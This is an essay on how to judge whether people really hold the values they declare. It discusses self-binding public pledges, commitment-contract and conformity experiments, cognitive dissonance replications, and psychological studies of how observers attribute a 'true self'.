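Conduct alone often can't settle whether a person holds a value he has declared. Eric Schwitzgebel, using himself as an example, says that he values his family over his work, but he leaves early, comes home late and takes more pleasure in his growing reputation than in his son's successes at school. He takes this as a sign that people know their own values poorly. The same facts would fit a man who does value his family more and keeps letting them down. If every lapse proved that the value was never there, nobody could fail to live up to his values. A person can also act against a value he once declared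 because he has changed his mind.

When a man says in public that his family comes first but is often away on trips, it matters how he responds to the inconsistency. If he thinks his wife's complaints are fair and turns down the next trip, there is good reason to say that he values his family and has been failing them. If he neglects them for years without minding and shrugs off every complaint, it is hard to see how his statement could still be true.

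### Telling an avowal from lip service

A useful test of whether someone stands behind a value he declares is whether he cares if the words change. Havel's greengrocer would display whatever slogan he was sent next. If head office replaced its promotion rule with an instruction to choose people who "fit in", a colleague who recites the rule only to satisfy personnel would recite the new one. Someone who stood behind the old rule would at least notice the change, and would probably argue.

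How a person takes criticism is another test of whether he means what he says. If he is sincere, he accepts that others may hold him to the value he declared, and when they point out a breach he answers with an apology, an explanation or a change in his conduct. He may also withdraw the declaration. A manager who admits that he no longer believes in promotion by merit has changed his values, but he isn't paying lip service to the old ones. Since people also apologize to escape punishment, the manager's response is better evidence of sincerity if he listens to a junior candidate who can't harm him.

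Guilt at a breach is a good sign that a person holds the value he declared, if the guilt doesn't depend on being found out. Observers can't see guilt directly, but they can see whether he puts things right before anyone asks, as Farebrother did. Neither guilt nor its absence is conclusive, though. Watson's man who feels guilty about moving away from his family doesn't think he ought to stay, so his guilt doesn't show what he values. Bulstrode's lack of guilt comes from his skill in finding excuses. One way to catch someone like him is to ask whether he would accept the same excuse from another person.

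Sacrifice is often the most persuasive sign that a speaker holds a value, but only if it runs against the speaker's other incentives. If the greengrocer took down his slogan, Havel says, he would lose his post as manager, his pay would fall, and his children's chances of higher education would be at risk. Nobody would doubt that he meant it. But refusing to make a ruinous sacrifice doesn't prove that someone lacks a value. Von Eschenbach discusses Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist who opposes biological warfare and is offered a job developing it when he has a family to support. If he took the job because he could find no other, he would be acting against his convictions, but he might still hold them. A small sacrifice that nobody demanded, like that of the manager who spends part of his Sunday covering the names on the files, can be better evidence than a large one that hardly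 anyone could bear.

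## Public commitment as a way of binding oneself

When the manager gives up part of a Sunday to cover the names on the files, he also gives up the chance to favor an old schoolfellow, because he can't recognize the file. Philosophers and economists use the term self-binding for acting now to make it difficult or impossible to abandon a chosen course later. Declaring a value in public can have the same effect. Once the manager has announced the promotion rule to his team leaders, he can still promote a friend, but he will have to face them afterward.

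The standard image of self-binding comes from the *Odyssey*. Anyone who hears the Sirens sing steers for their shore and dies there, so Ulysses stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* (1980), by the economist Thomas Schelling, opens with the passage, and the social theorist Jon Elster named his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens* after it.

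People's tastes change all day long without any conflict between what they want now and what they will want later. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, contrasts two hotel guests who both know that they will want to watch the late film. One asks for a room with a television, while the other asks for a room without one to thwart his later wish.

Most of the tricks that Schelling lists can be done in private, such as putting the alarm clock across the room or keeping no liquor in the house. But many resolutions can't be secured by physical arrangements like these, and courts won't enforce a promise that someone makes to himself. The person who receives a promise can always release the person who made it, so someone who has promised only himself to give up smoking can release himself whenever he wants a cigarette.

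A friend can be the other person that a promise to oneself lacks. Schelling observes that a person who bets a real friend that he won't smoke is risking respect rather than money. If he bets a large sum with someone who isn't a friend, he can probably avoid paying.

### A worked example

Economists often explain these reversals by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens right now. In the simplest version, everything later than now counts half. Suppose the effort of an hour's exercise is worth −6 to Ruth, and the well-being it brings the next day is worth +8. A week beforehand, both are in the future, so both count half, and exercise is worth 0.5 × (8 − 6) = +1. When the hour comes, the effort counts in full and the well-being still counts half, so exercise is worth −6 + 4 = −2, and she doesn't do it.

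Now suppose she has promised her friends that she will go, and they will immediately think less of her if she doesn't. The table sets this loss of face at 3.

| | Exercise | Skip, no pledge | Skip after the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A week before** | +1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| **At the moment** | −2 | 0 | −3 |

With the pledge, going to the gym is less bad than skipping it even at the moment of choice, so she goes. Any immediate loss of face above 2 would be enough. If her friends would find out only the following week, the loss would count half, like everything else in the future, and would have to exceed 4. The pledge therefore binds her more strongly if her friends are waiting at the gym door than if they ask at the end of the month how it went.

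A pledge can also be too weak or too strong. If she lost only 1 by skipping, she would skip anyway and lose face as well, so the pledge would leave her worse off. If she had the flu and exercise took 10 in effort, going would be worth 0.5 × (8 − 10) = −1 to her even a week ahead, so she would not want to go in that condition. With 3 at stake she would sensibly stay home, but with 7 at stake she would go anyway. A loss of 4 would be ideal, because she would then go whenever the effort was below 8, which is when she would have wanted to go a week before. Friends may come closer to this than a fixed fine would, since they usually forgive people who have the flu.

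Ruth will make the pledge only if she knows her own weakness. If she looks a week ahead, sees that exercise is worth +1 and assumes that she will go, she has no reason to involve her friends.

### Accepting a penalty as evidence of a value

The example suggests an argument that the public commitment better represents what Ruth values. The threat of losing face helps her only by getting her to exercise, so she would be foolish to accept it if she didn't care about exercising. By accepting it, she shows that she wants to go and that she sees her later wish to stay on the sofa as something to overcome.

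Binding oneself is evidence from conduct, so it should interest people who distrust what others say about themselves. If Bryan Caplan's repentant drunk asked his brother to pour away every bottle in the house, he would be doing something nobody with a simple preference for alcohol would do. Anyone who inferred what he wanted from his choices would have to count this request along with the drinking.

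The size of the penalty is a weaker sign of how much a person values something than one might expect. Someone who is sure of keeping a pledge can stake her whole reputation on it because she doesn't expect to lose it. A large stake mostly shows that a person expects strong temptation. A smoker who bets a month's wages that he will quit may care no more about his health than one who quits quietly.

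Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers a penalty of this kind, with money at stake instead of reputation. On the island of Mindanao in the Philippines, a bank's marketers recruited 2,000 smokers in the street and offered a contract to 781 of them, chosen at random. A smoker who signed opened an account with at least 50 pesos, about a dollar, and could add money but not withdraw it for six months. If he then passed a urine test for nicotine, the bank returned the money; otherwise, it gave the money to charity.

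Eighty-three people signed, about 11 percent of those offered the contract. The average signer put in some 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income. At the outset, 29 percent of signers said they wanted to stop smoking immediately, compared with 16 percent of decliners. This fits the argument, since people who accepted the penalty were more likely to want what it was meant to secure. Refusing the contract was much weaker evidence of what a person wanted, because 72 percent of decliners also wanted to stop at some point in their lives.

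Two-thirds of the signers failed and lost their deposits. They may still have wanted to quit but staked too little to overcome the craving. The smokers who failed had made an average of 7 deposits, compared with 21 for those who succeeded. But the smokers chose how much to deposit, so the successful ones may have been more determined or less addicted to begin with.

Six months after the contracts ended, with no money left at stake, the bank tested people again at a day or two's notice. Smokers who had been offered a contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those in a comparison group, of whom 8.9 to 14.7 percent passed. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people the bank couldn't find or who refused the test. The comparison includes everyone who received the offer, whether or not they signed, so the signers' keenness to quit can't explain the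 difference.

The contract may not explain all of the signers' success. In the largest wave of the study, 24 percent of the signers who took the later test passed it, compared with 18 percent of the decliners and 14 percent of the comparison group. The decliners had no contract binding them, so their slight advantage over the comparison group may be due to chance or to the offer prompting some of them to try. Two of the researchers, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, also had an interest in the subject because they had roles at stickK, a company that offers commitment contracts online.

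Social pressure, as well as money, may have held the signers to their plan. The bank sent most of them a collector every week, and 12 percent of smokers signed when the offer included these visits, compared with 4 percent when it didn't. Some probably liked the convenience, but Giné and colleagues think the visits may also have created this pressure. They cite a study by Felipe Kast and Dina Pomeranz, who found that people in Chile saved more when their peers monitored and reported on their saving.

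### Why the planner should outrank the person at the moment

The argument from penalties relies on siding with Ruth a week before over Ruth on the sofa. Elster gave a reason for doing so, which Schelling reports in a footnote. Usually only one of the two selves makes plans against the other. The self that wants to quit smoking throws out the cigarettes, while the self that wants to smoke thinks only about the next cigarette and does nothing to prevent a later attempt to quit. Elster proposed using this difference to identify the authentic self.

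The difference is often real, but people can also plan for bad ends. A drinker who hides a bottle in the garage in case his wife clears out the kitchen is planning ahead too. Schelling mentions girls with anorexia who learned to control their weight by vomiting and then couldn't stop. The strictness of their regime isn't proof that it represented what they valued most. He also worries that if the law enforced vows, the wrong self might act first and gain legal protection for its power to drink at the office or beat the children.

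Another defense of the planner is that Ruth sides with her except when it is time to exercise. Ruth wants to exercise a week before and is glad the day after if she did, but she isn't making any effort at either time. Schelling saw why this matters when he considered Captain Ahab in an early film of *Moby Dick*. Three sailors hold Ahab down so that the blacksmith can burn the stump of his leg closed, although he begs them not to, and afterward he bears them no grudge. Schelling at first thought the case was easy and that he would have thanked the sailors himself. Then he noticed that he was saying so "with a fearlessness that makes my decision suspect", because nobody was about to burn him.

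Schelling concludes that he can't determine whether an hour of agony is worth the years of life it makes possible, and that he is only taking sides. In the hardest cases, he thinks both selves may be authentic. He describes a patient who pleads every night for someone to end his life and is relieved every midday that nobody took him seriously. He then sees the problem as how to be fair to two people with opposite needs, rather than how to find the real one.

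That may be the right attitude to the dying patient, but it gives too much credit to Ruth's preference on the sofa. She knows nothing about exercise then that she didn't know a week earlier. She gives tomorrow half its weight, and if a friend asked her why tomorrow should matter so little, she would probably laugh and admit that she just didn't feel like going. She doesn't endorse the weighting she acts on. The patient, by contrast, may learn at night how bad the nights are and forget it during the day.

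The planner has the better claim to represent what a person values when a later impulse only makes the same facts feel different, and a weaker claim when the person learns something new. Arpaly's Emily had good reasons for quitting her doctorate that she hadn't noticed. If she had pledged to her family to finish, the pledge might have kept her in the wrong career for years. By contrast, the manager who finds an old schoolmate among the candidates learns nothing about the man's work, so his earlier rule should prevail.

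### Pledges made under group pressure

Ruth chose her penalty freely. Mark works in an office where everyone is signing an exercise pledge. He gets only 5 from exercise, so even a week beforehand it is worth 0.5 × (5 − 6) = −0.5 to him, and he would rather not do it. But if he would immediately lose 3 in his colleagues' esteem by refusing to sign, he signs. On the day, going is worth −6 + 2.5 = −3.5, so he goes if he would lose 4 by skipping. Ruth, who values exercise, would also go if she had made the same pledge. Someone who knew only that both had signed and turned up could not tell which of them values exercise more.

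Schelling's strongest objection to giving vows legal force was that others would coerce people into them. He mentions a Los Angeles judge who offered a mother convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of six months in jail if she agreed to sterilization. He also imagines couples who could give up the right to divorce when they applied for a marriage license, and asks who could believe they did so voluntarily. Once such a pledge is available, refusing it looks like admitting a lack of commitment. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a firm invites its managers to sign a statement about fair promotion, so a signature is weak evidence of what a manager values.

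Elster was more cautious about the analogy with Ulysses when he returned to it in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). He cites the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. A constitution is often a case of one group binding another rather than a people binding itself. Similarly, the person who drafts a pledge may be the only one who gives up nothing by keeping it.

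One way to test whether a pledge reflects what a person values is to ask whether he would have made it if refusals had been secret. Another is to ask whether he sought out the penalty or someone else presented it to him. Farebrother, who confessed to his rival unprompted, passes both tests. A pledge that fails them may still be worth enforcing, because the candidates who relied on a manager's signature have a claim on him even if he signed only because everybody else did.

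### Pledges kept after the value has gone

A pledge stays in force when the reasons for it change. Schelling imagines a man who has arranged to pay a forfeit if anyone sees him smoking, and then learns that he is dying of something else and may as well smoke. Suppose a bad knee reduces Ruth's benefit from exercise from 8 to 5, so that her numbers are now the same as Mark's. If she would lose 4 by skipping, she keeps exercising, although without the pledge she would no longer choose to, even when deciding a week ahead.

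Her attendance is then evidence that she values her friends' good opinion, or that she values keeping her word. People can value keeping their word for its own sake, and some would keep a vow out of loyalty to those who trusted it. But her friends would be wrong to infer that she still believes in exercise. They could find out whether she does by releasing her from the pledge and seeing whether she keeps going.

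A pledge is useful because it is hard to withdraw from, but this also makes it a poor record of a changing mind. If people could withdraw easily, they could do so whenever they were tempted, but a pledge with no way out would still bind them after they had honestly changed their minds. Friends usually compromise by letting a person withdraw if she explains herself and doesn't wait until just before the class.

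### Public and private commitment to a judgment

The loss of face in Ruth's example is an assumed number. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, measured how well people stick to something they have written down. They adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch in which students judge which of three lines matches another in length. The correct answer is easy to see, but the other participants all give the same wrong answer on 12 of every 18 trials. The 101 students went through two series of 18 trials.

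Some students sat face to face with three confederates of the experimenters. Others sat behind partitions and saw lights on a panel that they believed showed the other participants' answers. Some wrote down their own judgment before learning the others' answers, either on a pad that they wiped clean after each trial, on an unsigned sheet that they later threw away, or on a signed sheet that they knew they would hand to the experimenter. The table gives the average number of errors in the direction of the group.

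| | Wrote nothing | Erasable pad | Unsigned sheet | Signed sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Face to face** | 7.08 | not tried | 1.67 | 2.52 |
| **Behind partitions** | 5.92 | 3.90 | 1.37 | 1.38 |

The signed sheet reduced errors by about two-thirds or more, and the unsigned sheet worked just as well, even though nobody was going to collect it. Deutsch and Gerard guessed that students who wrote in ink felt as if others could see what they had written. They had no direct evidence for this, though the erasable pad, which only the student could read, had a weaker effect. Even the pad reduced errors significantly, so a commitment to oneself also had some effect.

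These students wrote down what they saw, and the public commitment helped them keep to their private judgment when a group contradicted them. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that social pressure can support a person's integrity as well as undermine it. Pressure in a group with a common aim undermined it. When they told students behind partitions that the best groups would win theater tickets, and nobody wrote anything down, errors rose to an average of 12.47.

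The experiment did not show how commitment affects people whose first judgment is wrong, because almost anyone can match the lines correctly when alone. The same pull toward consistency would presumably have led a mistaken student to keep his wrong answer. The groups were also small, with 11 to 15 students in each, and judging a line is very different from holding a value.

### When being noticed reduces effort

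In *When Intentions Go Public*, Gollwitzer, Sheeran and colleagues (2009) found that telling others about an intention can make a person less likely to act on it. Their explanation is that people who want to become a certain kind of person, such as a lawyer or a good parent, collect signs that they already are one. When others notice an intention, it can serve as such a sign, so the person feels less need to carry it out.

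In one study, 49 psychology students wrote down their two most important study plans for the coming week. The experimenter either read each student's plans or said the page was there by mistake and she would discard it. A week later, the students whose plans she had ignored reported acting on each plan on an average of 2.70 days, compared with 1.92 days for those whose plans she had read.

To measure effort directly, the researchers then asked 32 law students, all eager to succeed as lawyers, to what extent they intended to make the best use of opportunities to study law, and later gave them 45 minutes to work on criminal cases. Students whose answers the experimenter had checked with them worked for an average of 41.5 minutes, compared with 45.7 for those who had answered anonymously.

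A further study used a 40-minute video of a therapy session. The aspiring clinical psychologists who were most committed to that career watched for 39.2 minutes if their intention to watch such videos had gone unnoticed, but only 28.0 minutes if the experimenter had noted it. Whether the experimenter noted the intention made no difference among less committed students. Finally, law students who had told a small group about their plans felt more like lawyers afterward than students who had kept theirs to themselves.

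The result for the most committed students comes from only 13 people, and the four studies had between 24 and 63 participants each. If the effect is real, it is harder to infer from a broken resolution that a person didn't value what they announced, because the students who slacked after announcing their plans were those who cared most about the career.

The studies don't contradict the worked example, because no loss of face was at stake in them. The experimenter noticed the intention but gave no sign that she would check on it. The announcement may also have delivered part of the reward in advance. If 3 of Ruth's 8 came from feeling like someone who keeps fit, and telling her friends gave her that feeling immediately, she would get only 5 more from exercising. When the time came to exercise, it would be worth −3.5 to her, and the loss of face would have to exceed 3.5 instead of 2. Gollwitzer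 and colleagues suggest that the effect might disappear if the audience had power over the person, or if the intention were specific enough to check.

If the manager tells a dinner party that he believes in fairness, he may enjoy being fair-minded so much that he sees less need to act on that belief. But if he tells his team leaders that he will give written reasons for every promotion, they can ask for the reasons.

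### Whether arguing for a view changes it

A public commitment holds a person to a course of conduct, but it might also change his private attitude to match. The best-known explanation of how this could happen is Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. On this theory, people find it unpleasant to notice that they have acted against their own attitudes, and they often relieve the discomfort by changing the attitude.

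Psychologists have usually tested the theory by asking students to write an essay in favor of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. They stress to some students that they are free to refuse and simply instruct the others to write. Students who feel free can't blame the instructions, so they should feel more discomfort and change their attitudes more. In a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper with 30 participants, those who wrote against their own view under free choice changed their attitudes much more than the others.

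Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment, with some improvements, in 39 laboratories in 19 countries with 4,898 participants. People who freely chose to write against their own view did not differ significantly in attitude from people who were told to. But both groups ended up less opposed to the position they had argued for than people who had written on a neutral subject.

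Critics replied that the instructed group hadn't felt very constrained. On average its members rated their freedom at about the middle of the scale, perhaps because modern consent forms stress that participation is voluntary. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that psychologists had counted nine earlier studies as support for dissonance theory, although the instructed groups in those studies had rated their freedom even higher. They accept that one failed replication of one method doesn't refute the theory.

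Taken at face value, the results suggest that arguing for a position moves people somewhat toward it even when they had little choice about doing so, perhaps because they persuade themselves by thinking of arguments. This helps explain how people can come to believe what they first said under orders. It also makes it harder to tell their own values from imposed ones. If free choice had made the difference, a change of attitude would have been some evidence that the person took up the stance willingly. However, an essay for an experimenter is a weak form of public commitment, and a small shift in attitude to a policy is much less than a change in what somebody values.

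### The civilizing force of hypocrisy

Public commitments can bind people who never meant them. Elster called this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy" in his work on political debate, particularly in the assemblies that write constitutions. A speaker there can't expect to win votes by saying that a proposal would make him richer, so he has to claim that it serves the common good, even if he cares only about his own interests.

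Once he has made the claim, he must be consistent, so he can't drop the principle as soon as it stops serving him. He must also be plausible. If the principle matches his interest at every point, the others will see through it, so he has to choose one that conflicts with his interest somewhere. For example, a large dairy company might call for strict hygiene rules, supposedly for the sake of public health, in the hope of driving small farms out of business. If inspectors then find that the company's trucks are the dirtiest in the region, it will have trouble opposing a rule about trucks. To look less self-interested, its lobbyists may have to support grants that help small farms buy new equipment. The resulting law is fairer than the company wanted, though nobody on its board has come to care more about public health.

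The manager's director could find himself in the same position. He may have praised promotion by merit only because it gave him an excuse to pass over older staff. When the best candidate the following year is 61, the team leaders can quote his words to him. They could hold him to the rule without believing he valued it, and their success would be no evidence that he did.

The binding force of a public commitment depends on the audience. It works when listeners remember what a speaker said, can embarrass him, and accept only better reasons than his private ones. He has no need to hide his prejudices from people who share them, and if his listeners are worse than he is, the pressure to be consistent can hold a decent man to a vile declaration.

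Elster also saw that publicity has drawbacks. He compared the French assembly of 1789, which met in public, with the Philadelphia convention of 1787, which met in secret. Public debate encouraged speakers to appeal to principle, but it also encouraged them to seek the audience's approval and made it harder for them to back down. James Madison said in old age that if the Philadelphia delegates had committed themselves publicly at the start, they would have felt that consistency required them to stand their ground, whereas in secret no one felt obliged to keep an opinion he had stopped believing.

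## How people judge what someone else really values

Friends who see Ruth turn up at the gym will form an opinion about what she really values, and team leaders who quote the director's words back to him will form one about him. For about twenty years, philosophers and psychologists have run experiments on how people form these opinions. They usually describe someone who holds a belief and feels a pull against it, then ask participants whether the belief or the pull is really his.

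Mark Pierpont was an evangelical preacher known for urging gay people to seek a "cure" for their orientation. He was gay himself and constantly fought urges he considered sinful. The philosopher Joshua Knobe wrote about him in *The New York Times* in 2011, and the Uehiro Centre's *What is my "true self"?* also discusses his case. Many people would tell Pierpont to be true to himself by accepting his sexuality. According to Knobe, most philosophers think that people's deeply held commitments define them, so being true to himself would mean continuing to resist. Knobe thought neither answer captured what people ordinarily mean by a true self. He suspected that the idea includes a judgment about which lives are worth living.

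### The two Jims

Knobe and Erica Roedder had published an experiment in 2009 that supported the same conclusion. Some participants read about Jim, who lives among people who mostly believe in racial equality. He thinks they are more or less right and that he ought to advance everyone's interests equally. But he sometimes feels a pull in the other direction, and sometimes acts on it in ways that foster discrimination. He wishes he could stop feeling it. Other participants read about a Jim who lives among extreme racists. He thinks they are more or less right and that he ought to favor his own race. He too feels a contrary pull, sometimes acts on it in ways that foster racial equality, and wishes he could stop feeling it.

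The first Jim is drawn to discrimination and the second, who is loosely based on Huckleberry Finn, is drawn to equality. Each disowns that attraction, so theories that identify valuing with reflective endorsement imply that neither man values what he is drawn to. Participants tended to say that the first Jim did not value discrimination but that the second did value equality.

In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) repeated the experiment with 54 undergraduates. The students rated their agreement that, despite his conscious beliefs, Jim "actually values" what he feels drawn to, from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree). The average was 4.41 when Jim felt drawn to equality and 6.63 when he felt drawn to discrimination.

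That gap is large, more than one standard deviation. But the middle of the scale is 5, so the students agreed only mildly that the racist Jim values equality. They also rated only whether each Jim valued what he felt pulled toward, not whether he valued the norm he believed in. Some may have thought that the second Jim valued both.

### Liberals and conservatives on the same man

Newman, Paul Bloom and Knobe published a study in 2014 that compared the judgments of people with different moral views. Faraci and Shoemaker reprint its two stories in *Good Selves, True Selves*. In one, Mark is an evangelical Christian who thinks homosexuality is wrong and leads a seminar on resisting attraction to people of the same sex, but is attracted to men. In the other, Mark is a secular humanist who thinks homosexuality is perfectly acceptable and leads a seminar on resisting negative feelings about gay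 people, but has such feelings himself. Participants, who described themselves as liberal or conservative, judged which of Mark's attitudes expressed his true self. The table gives the two answers that Faraci and Shoemaker report, in rounded percentages.

| | Only his feelings | Both feelings and beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Evangelical Mark, liberal judges** | 57 | 30 |
| **Evangelical Mark, conservative judges** | 26 | 42 |
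| **Humanist Mark, liberal judges** | 38 | 43 |
| **Humanist Mark, conservative judges** | 68 | 20 |

Conservatives were about twice as likely to count Mark's belief alongside his feelings when he thought homosexuality was wrong as when he thought it was acceptable. Liberals showed the opposite tendency. Both groups read the same descriptions of Mark, so the difference must come from the people judging him.

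The judges' morals didn't fully determine their answers, however. Adding the two columns gives the share of people who included his feelings in his true self, which ranges from 68 to 88 percent. Even liberals mostly thought that the humanist's distaste for same-sex couples was part of who he really was. Faraci and Shoemaker find this remarkable because the leading philosophical theories of the true self locate it in a person's considered judgments. In this case, the private side better describes how people ordinarily talk.

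### Testing for a hidden step

Newman, De Freitas and Knobe proposed that people's idea of the true self explains why the students judged the two Jims differently. On this account, someone who thinks a pull is good tends to see it as part of Jim's true self, and so tends to say that he values it. To test this, they also asked the students whether Jim's true self, the person he is deep down, was drawing him toward equality or discrimination.

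If the account is right, answers to this question should differ between the two stories. Among students who read the same story, those who see the pull as more a part of Jim's true self should also be more willing to say that he values what he is drawn to. A mediation analysis estimates the effect of the story on true-self judgments and the link between those judgments and judgments of valuing. It multiplies the two estimates to find how much of the difference in valuing the true-self judgments account for. The researchers then drew many random samples from their data and recalculated the product for each, to see whether it could plausibly be zero.

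The students placed the pull toward equality deeper in the self, with an average rating of 4.07 against 5.63 for the pull toward discrimination, where lower again means more agreement. They gave the two Jims similar ratings on whether feelings or beliefs were drawing them, so neither explains the asymmetry. Their answers about the true self explained part of it. The 95 percent interval for that part ran from 0.12 to 1.64 in size, which excludes zero but leaves the size very uncertain. The students answered the question about valuing first, so some may have chosen their answer about the true self to fit, and a mediation analysis can't rule this out.

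Newman and colleagues ran the same test on three other judgments that people seem to make differently for good and bad conduct.

| Experiment | Participants | Judgment | Good version | Bad version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 54 | Jim values what he is drawn to (1 = strongly agree, 9 = strongly disagree) | 4.41 | 6.63 |
| **2** | 161 | A contented person is happy (1 = strongly disagree, 7 = strongly agree) | 6.25 | 5.21 |
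| **3** | 139 | A man who breaks his resolution shows weakness of will (1 = strongly disagree, 9 = strongly agree) | 2.74 | 5.73 |
| **4** | 327 | Praise or blame lost when an act is impulsive, not deliberate (9-point scale) | 0.30 | 0.69 |

In the second experiment, one version of a woman called Maria is a devoted mother, and another neglects her friends to chase celebrities. Both feel good nearly every day and are highly satisfied with their lives. Participants thought the social climber was less happy and that deep down she felt differently about her life. In the third, a professional assassin resolves to give up killing but then kills for money. In another version, he resolves to go on killing but quits because it feels wrong. Participants saw weakness of will mainly in the assassin who killed.

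The true-self ratings explained part of the difference each time, but the third experiment provides little evidence that people see everyone as good deep down. Participants' average agreement that the assassin had gone against his true self was 3.42 out of 9 when he killed and 2.67 when he quit. Both averages are on the side of disagreement, so participants mostly denied that killing went against his true self, though slightly less strongly than they denied it for quitting.

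Newman and colleagues' fourth experiment compared a man who calmly smashes a car window with one who does it in uncontrollable anger, and a man who deliberately gives away his jacket with one overcome by sympathy. Anger reduced blame more than sympathy reduced praise, though the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The researchers also asked participants whether the man had wanted to have the impulse, which is close to Frankfurt's second-order desire. Participants' answers about the man's true self explained the pattern, but their answers to this question did not.

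The fifth experiment is the most informative because it changed the supposed cause directly. The researchers told some of 570 adults that a man called John was evil at the core of his being, and told the rest that he was good at the core. Each participant then judged one of the earlier stories, with John as the main character. If the account is right, participants should be more likely to think John values the discrimination he feels drawn to when they believe he is evil.

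Across the four judgments combined, the description had a reliable effect in the predicted direction. The difference was 0.53 standard deviations for happiness, 0.35 for blame, 0.16 for weakness of will, and only 0.10 for valuing. If the researchers divided participants evenly, about 140 judged valuing, too few to distinguish an effect of 0.10 from zero. The direct test therefore provides the weakest evidence for valuing, the judgment that matters most here. One possible reason for the small effect is that the story still described John as wishing he could stop feeling the pull, which is hard to reconcile with being evil to the core.

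### Replication

Newman, Bloom and Knobe's study of Mark was the third in their paper. In the first study, people read about someone who had changed for the better or worse, for example from mistreating ethnic minorities to treating them with respect, and said whether the change came from the person's true self. The second used changes that conservatives would approve of, such as a promiscuous person becoming monogamous, and changes that liberals would approve of, such as a sexist coming to believe in equality.

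Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated these two studies with 803 Americans in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, a registered report, which means reviewers approved the plan before data collection began. The table compares effect sizes using partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the share of variation in answers that a factor explains, leaving out variation explained by the other factors.

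| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| **Good against bad changes, choosing true or surface self** | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| **Good against bad changes, rating on a scale** | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| **Judges' politics and the politics of the change** | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The first two effects were smaller in the replication, as Lee and Feldman had expected because the original study had only 130 participants. On average, participants attributed 2.72 of four good changes to the true self, 2.14 of four bad ones, and 1.46 of four neutral ones, such as switching between cats and dogs. They therefore still attributed, on average, more than half of the bad changes to the true self.

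The political effect was much larger in Lee and Feldman's replication than in the original study. On a nine-point scale, conservatives rated conservative changes 6.63 on average and liberal changes 5.57, while liberals rated conservative changes 4.89 and liberal changes 6.11. Lee and Feldman tested four times as many people and replaced the original's sliding scale with a nine-point one, but neither difference obviously explains so large an increase. Chambers (2025), in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"*, judged the replication a success overall.

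Not every story followed the pattern. As in the original, people attributed a romantic partner's change to the true self about equally whether the partner had improved or got worse. With a boss the result was reversed: 44 percent attributed a change for the better to the true self, and 59 percent a change for the worse. Perhaps people expect a boss who turns considerate to want something, though nobody tested that. Lee and Feldman did not try to replicate the study of Mark, the experiment closest to Pierpont's case, partly because it involved religion.

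De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, in *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, compared Americans with people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, where people tend to define themselves more by their relationships. In all four countries, participants attributed good changes to the true self more than bad ones, and to a similar degree. So did Americans who scored high on misanthropy. Strohminger, Knobe and Newman report in *The True Self* that people see their own true selves and other people's as equally good, although they usually judge themselves more kindly than others. They predict that societies with different morals will place different attitudes in the true self. They are describing a widespread belief, and treat whether anyone has a true self as a separate question.

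### Giving people the benefit of the doubt

David Faraci and David Shoemaker doubt that people always assume others are good deep down. In their experiments, Tom is a white man and a convinced racist who sees a Black man trip and fall. In some versions he spits on the man, and in others he goes against his beliefs and helps him up. Tom either grew up on an isolated island where everyone taught him racism, or grew up learning to respect all people equally and chose racism as an adult.

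Participants blamed Tom more for spitting if he had chosen racism (6.68 out of 7) than if he had learned it as a child (5.4). They praised him less for helping if he had chosen racism (4.28 out of 7) than if he had learned it (5.40). In a later study of 307 people, participants also thought that spitting expressed Tom's true self less if he had grown up with racism, but they did not think this of helping the man.

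Faraci and Shoemaker argue that if people assumed everyone is good deep down, they should be quick to credit the Tom who chose racism for his good deed and slow to blame him for his bad one, but the opposite happened. They accept that spitting on someone may simply be much worse than helping him up is good. But they point to a similar pattern in Knobe's experiment about a company head who doesn't care how his policy affects the environment. People tend to say that he harms it intentionally when the policy does harm, but not that he helps it intentionally when the policy helps.

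They propose that people give others the benefit of the doubt when an explanation from outside the person is readily available, such as a racist upbringing or an overwhelming emotion. The company head has no such excuse, and neither does the Tom who chose racism. This proposal fits the data better, but it doesn't remove the influence of morals. Jim's belief matches his culture in both stories, so an outside explanation for it is available in both. Yet participants were more willing to say that Jim valued the pull against that belief when the culture was racist. People may look for an outside explanation mostly when they disapprove of what they are explaining.

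The proposal also shows that judges consider the person's history. Two of the Toms commit the same act from the same belief, but participants distinguish between them by how they came to hold it. Faraci and Shoemaker add that people in experiments judge acts that did not affect them, and that someone Tom had spat on might be less generous. Similarly, the manager's brother might blame a biased promotion on their schooling, while the candidate he passed over might say it showed what he really values.

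### The debunking argument

These experiments suggest an argument against trusting anyone's opinion about which of a person's attitudes is the authentic one:

- People who know the same facts about a man disagree about which of his attitudes is authentic, and their disagreement follows their own morals.
- What he values does not depend on the morals of the people judging him.
- So their verdicts respond partly to something that has no bearing on what he values.
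- So their verdicts are poor evidence of what he values.

The Uehiro Centre's article makes the related objection that an account of who somebody really is should allow for traits that nobody likes, such as being a racist or an opportunist. If people leave out such traits because they dislike them, their idea of someone's true self reflects their own preferences as much as it describes that person.

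The first premise has good support, particularly from the political result in the replication. Participants also took account of feelings and upbringing, so the evidence does not show that verdicts depend only on morals. The argument is therefore strongest when the judge approves of one side of a conflict and disapproves of the other.

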